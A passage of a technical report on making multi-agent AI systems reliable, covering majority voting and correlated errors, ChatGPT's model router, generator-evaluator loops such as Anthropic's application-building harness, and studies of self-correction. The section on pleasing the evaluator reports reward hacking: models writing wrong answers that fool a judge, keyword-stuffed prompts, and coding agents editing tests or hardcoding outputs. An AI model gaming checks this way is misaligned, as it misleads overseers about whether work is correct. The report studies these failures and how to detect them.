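| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The same model had an error rate of at most 8% on every step of the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Its typical mistake was to drop one checker from a long row of the same colour, so the board it returned was too short.

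This experiment does not fully test MAKER, because its voting had no red-flagging. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that red-flagging would catch errors that a model makes consistently. But MAKER's parser rejected any position with a missing disk, and a similar count of checkers would have rejected the boards that were too short. Voting might then have succeeded on these steps, though it would have needed extra calls. It would still fail where the usual mistake leaves a plausible board.

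LEAD gives the model more context when the votes disagree. It has the model generate runs of eight moves, starting from the current position and the one before it, and discards any run that contradicts a move already made. Each remaining run counts as one vote on the disputed move. A model that gets a hard step wrong at the start of a reply often gets it right in the middle of one. With 13 checkers per side, LEAD used nearly five times as many tokens as plain voting.

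The method relies on disagreement between votes to identify hard steps. On the largest boards, the initial votes from GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B were so often unanimous for a wrong move that the researchers had to raise the number of initial votes to 70. The hard steps also differed from model to model, which suggests that combining votes from several models might help.

### How often models share mistakes

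Like retries, extra votes don't help with inputs that the model gets wrong every time, and two recent papers report results close to that case. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) tested models that vote on people's behalf. Claude chose the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the people it represented, and five runs served the worst-represented group no better than one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that on most problems in a hard science test, small models were less likely to be right after a vote over 64 answers than with a single answer. The model's most common answer to these problems was wrong, and more samples made it more likely to win the vote.

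In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) turned reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models and collected eight answers to each problem. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on the MATH-500 competition problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also reduced the number of problems that the models usually got wrong, by a factor of 2.7 on average. On MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of the errors with reasoning on or off.

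Votes from different companies' models aren't independent either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. If models picked wrong options at random, the rates would be 33% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of the excess agreement may come from the questions. But more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

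A majority vote can be wrong when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got an exam question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting provided no way to identify which one. The vote also gave weaker models as much weight as the best one, which may explain part of the gap between the vote and the best model.

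*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how quickly extra votes become less useful. If the votes of n models have a correlation of γ, the vote share varies as much as it would with n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. If some inputs lead most of the voters to the same wrong answer, adding voters cannot bring the error rate below the share of such inputs.

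This also limits what a reviewer can learn from the votes. A step that takes 18 rounds deserves a look, and a reviewer could find it among a million others by sorting the log. A unanimous vote is much weaker evidence that a step is right. Althoubi cites Ding's finding that gpt-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed, although Ding's records didn't show which version of the model produced each answer.

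### Tasks without a supplied plan

The prompt gave MAKER its strategy and defined a single step. Models suggest this strategy more often than any other for this puzzle, so they could probably have supplied it themselves. Most office work has no such recipe, and two good answers may be worded differently, so exact matching doesn't work.

Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which the model finds the steps itself, using multiplication of five- and six-digit numbers. Several model calls each propose a way to split the problem into two simpler ones, and other calls vote for the best proposal. The system splits the parts in the same way, up to a fixed depth, then solves the smallest ones and votes on how to combine the results. As the researchers required more votes, the success rate rose to 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit ones. They call this preliminary, and the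 test was limited to a task with one exact answer and a method that appears in every model's training data.

Cognizant AI Lab, which developed MAKER, doesn't seem to have published much follow-up work on it. Its May 2026 research update, *Latest AI Research & Innovations*, describes work on training methods, web research and simulated societies, but no extension of MAKER to other tasks.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader success. In this system, from the company Lyzr, a model divides up business tasks such as checking invoices and analysing contracts. Small models from three companies then vote on each part, and software groups answers with similar meanings. The researchers report 3.4 errors per million actions with up to 13 votes, compared with 50,000 for a single small model.

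That figure is hard to believe. Measuring such a low rate directly would take around a million graded actions. The theory behind the figure assumes independent errors, yet the researchers put the correlation between different companies' models at about 0.08. The error rate could be as high as 0.4%, or 4,000 per million, by their own formula for correlated errors. They acknowledge that voting can't correct a mistake all the models share, and that it failed on ambiguous tasks and tasks that needed specialist knowledge.

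## Routing requests between models: GPT-5 in ChatGPT

A router sends difficult requests to a stronger model and the rest to a cheaper or faster one, whereas voting improves reliability by making extra calls to the same model. OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), GPT-5 was several models behind a router, though many users assumed it was a single model.

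### What the router chose between

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, gpt-5-main, that answered most questions and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, for harder ones. The router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools, and any explicit request from the user, such as "think hard about this". When a user reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model took over.

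The model a request is routed to affects both the accuracy and the safety of the answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, got 55% right without web access, and the fast model, gpt-5-main, got 46%. Testers also tried known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) on requests about non-violent crime. gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe output 99.5% of the time and gpt-5-main 93.4%.

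OpenAI kept training the router on data from real use: when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. The first two signals probably miss some routing mistakes, because a user who doesn't notice that a fast answer is wrong has no reason to switch models and may even prefer that answer. Correctness is a better signal, but measuring it requires a way to check the answer.

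OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) announced that GPT-5 would replace five older models, including GPT-4o and o3, as the default for signed-in users. Paying users could bypass the router by choosing GPT-5 Thinking from a menu. OpenAI planned to combine the two branches into a single model "in the near future".

### The launch-day fault and the safety route

The router was out of service for part of its first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reproduced in Willison (2025). Altman promised to show more clearly which model was answering and to make it easier to turn on reasoning by hand. OpenAI was also adjusting the router's decision boundary, the point at which a request counts as hard enough for the stronger model.

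Later that month, OpenAI added a menu with Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. The Decoder reported that some users had found the routing opaque, and that some suspected OpenAI was using it to send expensive requests to cheaper models. With the menu, users could at least ask the same question in both Fast and Thinking modes and compare the answers.

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a second use for the router. When a message touched on a sensitive or emotional subject, ChatGPT could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. Some people who had chosen GPT-4o objected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system chose a model separately for each message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

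On October 3, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, and found that it now handled signs of acute distress as well as the reasoning model did. ChatGPT then began sending messages showing such signs to GPT-5 Instant instead, to give help more quickly. The same message could therefore have gone to different models in September and October, even if the router classified it the same way.

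### Why OpenAI withdrew automatic switching

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. Their requests then went to the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected reasoning themselves. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presented the change as a way to save money.

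*OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a brief summary of the news coverage, gives another reason for the rollback. The router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, but it had also reduced daily ChatGPT users, because people preferred quick answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argued that OpenAI should have taught people why slower answers can be better.

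These figures don't show that the router classified requests badly, because even a router that identified every hard question correctly could drive away people who don't want to wait. The right route depends on how much time and money greater accuracy is worth, and users and the company may disagree about that.

Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching for another nine months. OpenAI retired it for them on September 14, 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, although ChatGPT can still switch models for safety. By that date, GPT-5.6 Sol handled both instant answers and deeper reasoning for these subscribers, which fulfilled part of OpenAI's 2025 plan to merge the branches.

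### Model selection in late 2026

Most people now choose how long ChatGPT should think. As of December 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists the levels Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. Plus subscribers can go up to High, and Pro subscribers can use all five. In the newest menu, the first four levels use GPT-6.2, while the Pro level still uses GPT-6 Pro. Free and Go users get a smaller model called Luna and can select "Think" for harder questions.

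In 2025, the phrase "think hard about this" in a prompt was one of the signals the router used to choose a model. According to an October 2026 version of the same OpenAI help page, Plus and Pro subscribers could not change the thinking level by asking ChatGPT to "think harder".

ChatGPT still makes some choices automatically. In ChatGPT Business, the plan for companies, it can add reasoning while the menu still shows Instant, unless the user changes a setting. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* cautions that this may use up the user's reasoning allowance. ChatGPT can also switch models when a user reaches a usage limit. On the $200 Pro plan, it moves users who reach the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 at Medium.

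OpenAI has also brought automatic model selection to dots, its agents that keep working between conversations. Sood (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* that a dot picks a model for each task and can use several on one job, much as an orchestrator chooses workers.

Users have never had a complete view of these choices. They could ask ChatGPT which model was active, but they had to think to ask. According to an OpenAI help page from mid-2026, ChatGPT always showed a record of its thinking if the user had selected Thinking, but might not show one if Instant had switched to Thinking automatically and the reasoning was brief. Even a user who knows which model answered can't tell whether the other model would have done better.

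### How much a wrong route costs

Suppose that 70% of requests are easy and 30% are hard. A small model is right on 95% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones, while a large model is right on 97% of both. The router sends 10% of each kind to the wrong model. For 1,000 requests, the expected results are:

| Request | Model | Number | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small | 630 | 598.5 | 31.5 |
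| Easy, misrouted | Large | 70 | 67.9 | 2.1 |
| Hard | Large | 270 | 261.9 | 8.1 |
| Hard, misrouted | Small | 30 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| All | | 1,000 | 943.3 | 56.7 |

The system sends 34% of requests to the large model and answers 94.3% of all requests correctly. The 70 easy requests misrouted to the large model waste money but don't reduce accuracy. The 30 hard requests misrouted to the small model make up only 3% of requests but cause about a quarter of the errors. The small model gets 15 of them wrong, while the large model would have got about one wrong.

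Because the two mistakes have such different consequences, the operator may want to move the decision boundary. Suppose a lower boundary makes the router misroute fewer hard requests (5%) but more easy ones (20%). Accuracy then rises to 95.2%, and the large model's share of requests rises to 42.5%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the large model's price and the harm a wrong answer does.

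### Finding the wrong routes

As in the refund example, the router's only output is a short label. The operator can log it, audit it and override it with a rule, such as one that sends every question about medicine doses to the large model. The log should also record which model each label led to, since OpenAI changed which model received sensitive messages within weeks.

Counting the labels can reveal a broken router. If every request in the example went to the small model, the large model's share would fall from 34% to zero, which could trigger an alarm within minutes. Accuracy would fall to 81.5%. Something similar probably happened on GPT-5's launch day, although Altman didn't specify in his post where the requests went.

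A misrouted request raises no error later, so a count won't reveal individual mistakes. To find them, the operator has to run a sample of requests through both branches and compare the answers.

Even then, one comparison per request isn't enough. In the example, the small model receives 660 of the 1,000 requests. Suppose the operator also runs 200 of these, about nine of them hard, through the large model. If the two models' errors are independent, the large model will be right and the small one wrong on about 14 of the 200. Only about a third of those 14 will be hard requests, and the rest will be easy ones that the small model happened to get wrong.

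Repeating the call helps separate hard requests from easy ones, because the small model fails half the time on hard requests and only 5% of the time on easy ones. If it fails on the same request every time, the operator should send that request to the large model, however easy it looks. All of this assumes that someone can tell which answer is right, which may take a clinician's judgement when the message is from a person in distress.

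The operator should also sample the large model's requests. In the example, about a fifth of them are easy, and users are unlikely to complain about getting a better model than they need.

### Routers against simple baselines

A router's accuracy means little without a comparison. The simplest alternatives are to send everything to one model, or to split requests at random in the same proportion as the router does. In the example, they give:

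| Policy | Right | Sent to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Always the small model | 81.5% | 0% |
| Random split | 86.8% | 34% |
| The router | 94.3% | 34% |
| A router that makes no mistakes | 95.6% | 30% |
| Always the large model | 97.0% | 100% |

The router is 7.6 points more accurate than a random split with the same share of large-model calls, so its labels are useful. But it is less accurate than using the large model for every request. Even a perfect router would be less accurate, because the large model is slightly better on easy requests too. The only reasons to route here are cost and speed.

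A router can beat the best single model only when the models have different strengths. If the small model were right on 99% of easy requests, two points more than the large one, a perfect router would reach 98.4% accuracy overall, compared with 97% for the large model alone. If the router sent 10% of each kind of request to the wrong model, accuracy would fall to 96.9%, slightly below the large model's.

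*RouteLLM* (2024) trained routers on people's preferences between answers from a strong model and a weak one, and in some tests it more than halved costs without losing quality. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared many routing methods under the same conditions, using more than 400,000 records from 33 models on 21 datasets. The models had different strengths, so a perfect router would have gained a lot from combining them. However, many of the methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. The routers fell well short of a perfect one, mainly because they often picked a model that could not answer the question when another could.

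A team considering a router should therefore test it on the team's own requests against the best single model and against a random split at the same cost. It should repeat the test whenever it changes a model. If the small model in the example improved from 50% to 90% on hard requests, it would be right 93.5% of the time when used for everything, and the router would add only about two points.

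## Generator and evaluator loops: building applications and revising text

In an evaluator loop, a generator writes a draft and an evaluator either accepts it or sends it back with comments. The evaluator therefore has a draft to judge, whereas a router must choose a model before any answer exists. The extra rounds are worthwhile only if the comments are right and the generator acts on them.

### Three agents and a game maker

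Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026) describes an ambitious loop of this kind. A harness is the software that runs a model, supplies its tools and stores its work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* identifies the builder of this harness as Prithvi Rajasekaran, who wanted Claude to produce whole applications from a request of one to four sentences.

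A planner agent first expands the request into a product specification. Rajasekaran told it to be ambitious about features but to leave out technical details, because a wrong detail would cause errors in everything built on it. A generator agent then writes the code one feature at a time, in stages called sprints, and an evaluator agent tests each sprint.

Before the generator writes any code for a sprint, it proposes what it will build and how to test it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on what "done" means. For one sprint, on a level editor, they agreed on 27 criteria.

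The evaluator tests the sprint by clicking through the application as a user would, using a browser control tool called Playwright. It also checks the server's replies and the database. It then scores the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score falls below its fixed minimum, the sprint fails, and the generator gets a list of faults and tries again.

Rajasekaran asked for a program for making retro video games, and ran the request with Claude Opus 4.5 both in the harness and as a single agent.

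| | Single agent | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Result | Looked plausible, but the game ignored all input | Playable, with flaws |

The single agent's characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the controls, because the code linking them to the running game was broken. The harness's game worked, but the player's character overlapped with a platform after jumping onto it, and a wall too high to jump blocked the way.

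The evaluator's fault reports were specific enough to act on. In one, a tool that should have filled a rectangle with tiles placed them only at the start and end of the drag. In another, a request to reorder animation frames failed because the server treated the word "reorder" as a frame number. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a conference talk by two Anthropic staff, add that the unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, had missed this second fault.

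Each design was run only once, and the engineer who built the harness also judged the results, so these runs are demonstrations rather than a controlled trial. The harness run cost as much as 22 single-agent runs would have. The single agent also worked from the one-sentence request, while the harness's generator had a specification with 16 features. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the evaluator, the planner or the extra spending.

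An earlier experiment by Rajasekaran on web page design shows how easily these effects mix. Both the generator and the evaluator had the grading criteria in their prompts. Even before the evaluator had commented, the first drafts were noticeably better than pages made without such a prompt.

### An evaluator that excuses faults

Rajasekaran separated the generator from the evaluator because agents tend to praise their own work, even when a person can see it is mediocre. In early runs, the separate evaluator was lenient too. It found real faults but judged them minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed faults that appeared only in unusual cases.

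To correct this, Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with, and changed its instructions. This took several rounds. The logs listed the faults the evaluator had found as well as its verdict, so he could tell whether it had missed a fault or had found it and passed the work anyway. Those two problems need different instructions. Even after tuning, the evaluator missed small layout problems and bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

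*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes similar problems with agents that grade code. They often read the code without running it, and their tests were too few or too simple. Some repaired the generator's code before grading it, which hid the defects. Others dismissed failing tests by arguing that the generator's different behaviour was acceptable. More detailed instructions improved the grading up to the fourth version of the prompt, but the even more detailed fifth version made it worse.

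### What a stronger model made unnecessary

Parts of a harness compensate for weaknesses of a particular model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to finish early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context. An earlier harness therefore cleared the context from time to time and started a fresh agent with a written handoff. Rajasekaran dropped these resets with Opus 4.5, which mostly lacked the habit. (Prabaker and Wilson credit the change to Opus 4.6.)

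Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness. He first cut it drastically, but the smaller version couldn't match the earlier results and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered, so he switched to removing one part at a time. During this work, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which could stay coherent through longer jobs, so he dropped the sprints and had the evaluator test the application after a complete build instead of after each feature. He kept the planner because without it the generator built applications with fewer features.

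The simplified harness built a music production program that runs in a web browser, in just under four hours and for about $125.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 5 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 9 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 7 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 11 min | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 10 min | $4.06 |

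The three evaluations cost $10.39, or 8% of the total. The two later builds, which acted on the evaluator's comments, cost $42.77, or 34%, about four times as much as the evaluations.

In its first evaluation, the evaluator reported that users couldn't drag pieces of music along the timeline, and in its second, that the record button didn't capture any sound. The specification or the purpose of the program clearly required these features. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator could operate the controls but couldn't judge the music, which Prabaker and Wilson call poor.

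Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth using when the model can't do the task reliably alone. With Opus 4.6, some tasks that had needed the evaluator no longer did, and checking them was unnecessary overhead. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so even fewer tasks probably need an evaluator now.

### The verification subagent

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends a smaller arrangement, the verification subagent. When the main agent finishes a piece of work, it starts a second agent that only tests that work. The second agent receives the work, the success criteria and testing tools.

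This handoff can be short because a tester can try something out without knowing how or why the main agent built it. In general, though, the same guide warns against dividing one job among agents by role. In an experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

The most important failure of verification subagents, which the guide calls the "early victory problem", is approving work after only one or two passing tests. Anthropic advises developers to tell the subagent to run the complete test suite, try several scenarios, and confirm that inputs that should fail do fail. The subagent may still ignore these instructions, so where a test suite exists, it is safer to have ordinary code run it and block approval until every test passes.

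In Anthropic's sample program, a failed verification sends the list of problems back to the main agent. After three failed attempts the program stops with an error, so the rejected work doesn't reach the next step by default. The guide says that more capable orchestrators can increasingly judge a worker's output themselves, which makes a separate verifier less necessary.

### Self-correction without outside help

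*Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023) popularised having a single model draft, criticise and revise its own output, with no further training. Later that year, Huang and colleagues found that without outside feedback, models largely failed to correct their reasoning and sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers. Almost every new system in the survey bases its criticism on something outside the model, such as the result of running code, a retrieved document or a solver. Papers that rely on unaided self-correction have become rare.

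The two findings from 2023 can both be right, because revision can improve some qualities of a text and not others. Chen and colleagues cite a study of literary translation, with nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. Improvements in how fully the translation conveyed the original were smaller and less consistent. A reader may therefore prefer the revised version for its better prose even if it contains the same mistakes.

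Neither result shows why a revision fails. The criticism may be wrong, or the model may fail to act on correct criticism.

### Revision with exact feedback

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ruled out the first of those explanations in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. They gave models writing tasks whose requirements a program can check completely. After each draft, the program reported every remaining fault, so any failure after that came from the revision.

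The tasks came in three types, with 480 of each. Length tasks required an exact number of words and several specified words or phrases. Lexical tasks required particular words, sometimes in particular positions or at the ends of sentences. Compositional tasks required a fixed number of sentences and also banned certain words or limited sentence length.

Suppose a model has to write exactly 120 words and include "harbour", "permit" and "Tuesday". Its draft has 131 words and lacks "permit". The program reports both word counts, the number of words to delete (11), and the missing word. The model must then add "permit" and still end up 11 words shorter. It can revise up to eight times, and the run ends as soon as a draft meets every requirement.

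The table gives the share of tasks that six of the 19 models had completed.

| Model | Length, first draft | Length, one revision | Length, eight revisions | Lexical, eight revisions | Compositional, eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 8.4% | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% |
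| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 5.2% | 15.6% | 43.3% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

The two strongest models almost always succeeded when given exact feedback, but they usually needed more than one revision. Sol had completed about a third of the length tasks after one revision and 96% after four. The paper's title therefore describes most of the models fairly but hardly fits these two, at least on tasks this simple. Among the other models, size was a poor predictor of success. The small Llama model beat Qwen3.7 Plus on length tasks but lost to it on lexical tasks.

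To test whether some models do better only because they start from better drafts, Jiang and colleagues gave different models the same drafts on 240 length tasks. Starting from Qwen3 14B's drafts, Llama 3.1 8B completed 84.6% of the tasks and Qwen3 14B completed 15.8%. Starting from Llama's drafts, Llama completed 76.2% and Qwen completed 17.1%. Llama did better with Qwen's drafts than with its own, so its advantage came from revising.

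The researchers also kept a draft fixed and varied how many words the model had to add or delete. Each model had its own pattern of responses, which carried over to new texts. Qwen3 32B could delete too much when asked for cuts and add too little when asked for additions. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged for any request between deleting 10 words and adding 20. More precise comments would not help such a model, because the comments already gave the exact number of words to add or delete.

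### Evidence for self-correction

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Refining Over Resampling*. They used no outside feedback. A model wrote eight separate solutions to a maths problem, then spent four rounds rewriting, criticising and correcting each one. The final answer was the one that most of the revised solutions gave.

This usually beat taking a vote over eight unrevised solutions in tests on four fairly small models and five sets of problems. The largest gain was on the MATH-500 competition problems, where Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 29.4% to 58.0%. Individual corrections often went wrong, but the other solutions could outvote one that revision had spoiled. This may be why the method avoided the damage that Huang and colleagues found.

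The researchers also ran the method without the criticism step, so the model corrected each solution with no comments on it. The table gives the accuracy on MATH-500.

| Model | Vote only | Revision without criticism | Revision with criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.4% | 55.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.0% | 80.4% | 81.6% |

The smaller model kept more than nine tenths of its gain when it received no criticism. It seems to have benefited mainly from making further attempts while able to see its previous work. Some of its first solutions may have been unfinished or badly formatted, which a second pass would fix without finding any error in the reasoning.

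The comparison also favours revision because both methods get eight solutions, but revision uses more computing. Each revised solution takes 13 calls (one to write it and three in each of four rounds), for 104 in all, while the plain vote takes eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give the vote equal computing. Revision was not always the most accurate method. With Llama 3.1 8B, using a separate scoring model to choose among the eight unrevised solutions was slightly more accurate on a set of olympiad problems, at 24.0% against 22.5%.

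### Detecting, describing and repairing

A round of revision helps only if the evaluator detects the fault and describes it well enough to act on, and the generator repairs it without causing new damage. Anthropic's early evaluator often missed faults because it tested too little, and it sometimes detected a fault but didn't require a repair. Jiang's program detected and described faults perfectly, but many models still failed to repair them.

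Suppose an evaluator detects 80% of faulty drafts and describes the fault usefully in 90% of those, and the generator then repairs 70% of the drafts with useful descriptions. One round fixes 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 50%, of the faulty drafts. An evaluator that detected every fault would raise this only to 63%, because some faults would still be described poorly or left unrepaired.

As with the editing evaluator in the refund example, a round can also damage good work. Suppose the evaluator rejects 10% of good drafts by mistake and the generator spoils half of those, or 5% of the good drafts. The effect on the total depends on how many drafts were good to begin with. For 1,000 drafts:

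| Good at the start | Repaired | Spoiled | Good after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 202 | 30 | 772 |
| 900 | 50 | 45 | 905 |
| 950 | 25 | 48 | 928 |

If x is the share of drafts that are good, the repairs and the damage cancel out when x × 0.05 = (1 − x) × 0.504, or x is about 91%. When the share of good drafts is higher than that, the loop makes the results worse. This fits Rajasekaran's observation that the evaluator was useful only on tasks the model couldn't yet do reliably, and it is one way unaided self-correction could lower accuracy.

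An exact checker avoids the damage because it never rejects a good draft. In Jiang's experiment, the run stopped at the first success, so extra rounds could not reduce the number of completed tasks, though they could cost money.

### When to stop

Evaluator loops usually stop when a score passes a threshold or they reach a maximum number of rounds, as in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence for setting that maximum. They found that models made nearly all their progress on compositional tasks in the first few revisions, while several were still improving on length tasks near the eighth.

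The researchers continued 144 failed runs for up to 32 revisions, but only 12 succeeded. Ten of those 12 used Llama 3.1 8B. Another 19 runs filled the model's context before they could finish.

A repeated draft is a warning that a run may fail, and a program can detect exact repeats with almost no computation. Depending on the type of task, 79% to 90% of failed runs contained a draft identical to an earlier one. Among length tasks still unsolved after four revisions, runs with more repetition were much less likely to succeed later, even after the researchers controlled for how close the current draft was to the target.

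What the program should do next is less clear. Jiang and colleagues tried deleting the earlier drafts and comments from the context while keeping the current draft and its fault report. On selected length tasks, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's chance of writing something new in the next round by 42 percentage points, but raised its final success rate by only 11 points, to 21.7%. For GLM-4 9B, the gains were 49 and 5 points. With other models and tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition more likely. Switching to a model that revises better, or passing the case to a person, seems more likely to help than another round with the same model.

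When the evaluator judges quality rather than checking an exact requirement, the loop should also keep its earlier drafts. In the web design experiment, which ran for five to 15 rounds, scores generally rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last. Stopping early also risks missing a more original design. In one run, the generator spent nine rounds on a polished but conventional page for an art museum, then replaced it in the tenth with a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through.

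### Learning to please the evaluator

The generator gets its feedback from the evaluator, not from the person who will use the result. If the evaluator has a weakness, a draft can score higher by taking advantage of it, which researchers call reward hacking.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned during training to write wrong solutions that got a "Yes" from its evaluator, apparently by exploiting a tendency to agree. The model solved problems, and the evaluator answered questions about each solution without having the correct answer. Training rewarded the model for solutions that got favourable replies. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off. When the researchers continued training far beyond that point, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply.

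The researchers then gave the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the problems, and even 1% was enough to prevent the collapse. This result is encouraging for anyone who can check a few cases by hand, although it comes from one training method.

Training changes the model over many rounds, so it is more likely to exploit the evaluator's weaknesses than a loop that revises one draft a few times. But a revision loop can exploit them too. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) points out that comments in the context also push each new draft towards whatever the evaluator scores highly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case between training and revising a single draft, in which a program repeatedly rewrote another model's prompt to raise the score from a judge. The program detected that certain keywords raised the score, and changed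 the prompt so that every explanation began with a stock passage full of them. The scores went up, although the passage added nothing.

The judge in that project was also less reliable than it had seemed. Its developers adjusted its prompt on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it agreed only 51.9% of the time. Developers who tune an evaluator by reading its mistakes, as Rajasekaran did, should therefore test it on cases they didn't use for tuning.

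The generator needs the same kind of test. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) warns that a coding agent may edit a test instead of fixing the code, or write the expected output directly into the program. It recommends holding back some tests while the agent works, and never letting it disable a failing check.

*PlayCompass* (2026) used a hidden standard of this kind to compare two loops that build video games. The evaluator's criteria stayed fixed in one loop and changed during the work in the other. A separate model scored the games against criteria hidden from both loops. Across 55 tasks, the loop with changing criteria led by 9.3 points on the third with the weakest starting games and by about 3 points on the rest. However, the developers had settled on their design after seeing loops run on 29 of these tasks, and the two loops also differed in how they scheduled and accepted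 revisions.

For tasks with definite answers, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) gives a way to measure the problem. The researcher keeps a set of correct answers that neither the generator nor the evaluator has access to, and after each round subtracts the share of outputs that are correct from the share that the evaluator accepts. If the evaluator accepts 70% of drafts in the first round and 90% in the fifth, while the correct share stays at 65%, the gap grows from 5 points to 25. In that case, the later rounds have made the drafts more convincing to the evaluator but have not increased the number that are correct.

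## A lead agent with parallel workers: Anthropic's research system

Some questions require more reading than one agent's context can hold. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes an orchestrator with workers for such questions. Anthropic calls the orchestrator the lead agent and the workers subagents. The system runs Claude's Research feature, which searches the web and the user's connected services, such as Google Workspace.

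### One question, from plan to citations

Anthropic once asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A single agent searched slowly, one query after another, and failed to find the answer. The research system split the job among workers and succeeded. It handles a question like this in six steps (the sample assignment in step 2 is invented):

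1. **Plan.** The lead agent works out an approach and saves its plan outside its context. The software truncates the context beyond 200,000 tokens, and the plan could otherwise be lost.
2. **Assign.** The lead agent creates workers and gives each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on the task. One worker might get ten companies, with instructions to use official filings and return one line per director.
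3. **Search.** The workers run at the same time, each in its own context. After each search, a worker assesses the results, looks for gaps and writes its next query.
4. **Report.** Each worker condenses what it found and returns that to the lead agent.
5. **Combine.** The lead agent merges the reports and decides whether it needs more research. If so, it can create more workers or change its strategy.
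6. **Cite.** A separate citation agent receives the draft and the documents, and finds the places in them that support the draft's claims.

The lead agent's prompt contains rules for how much effort to spend. Finding a simple fact needs one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison may need 2 to 4 workers making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may need more than 10 workers.

### What the lead agent never sees

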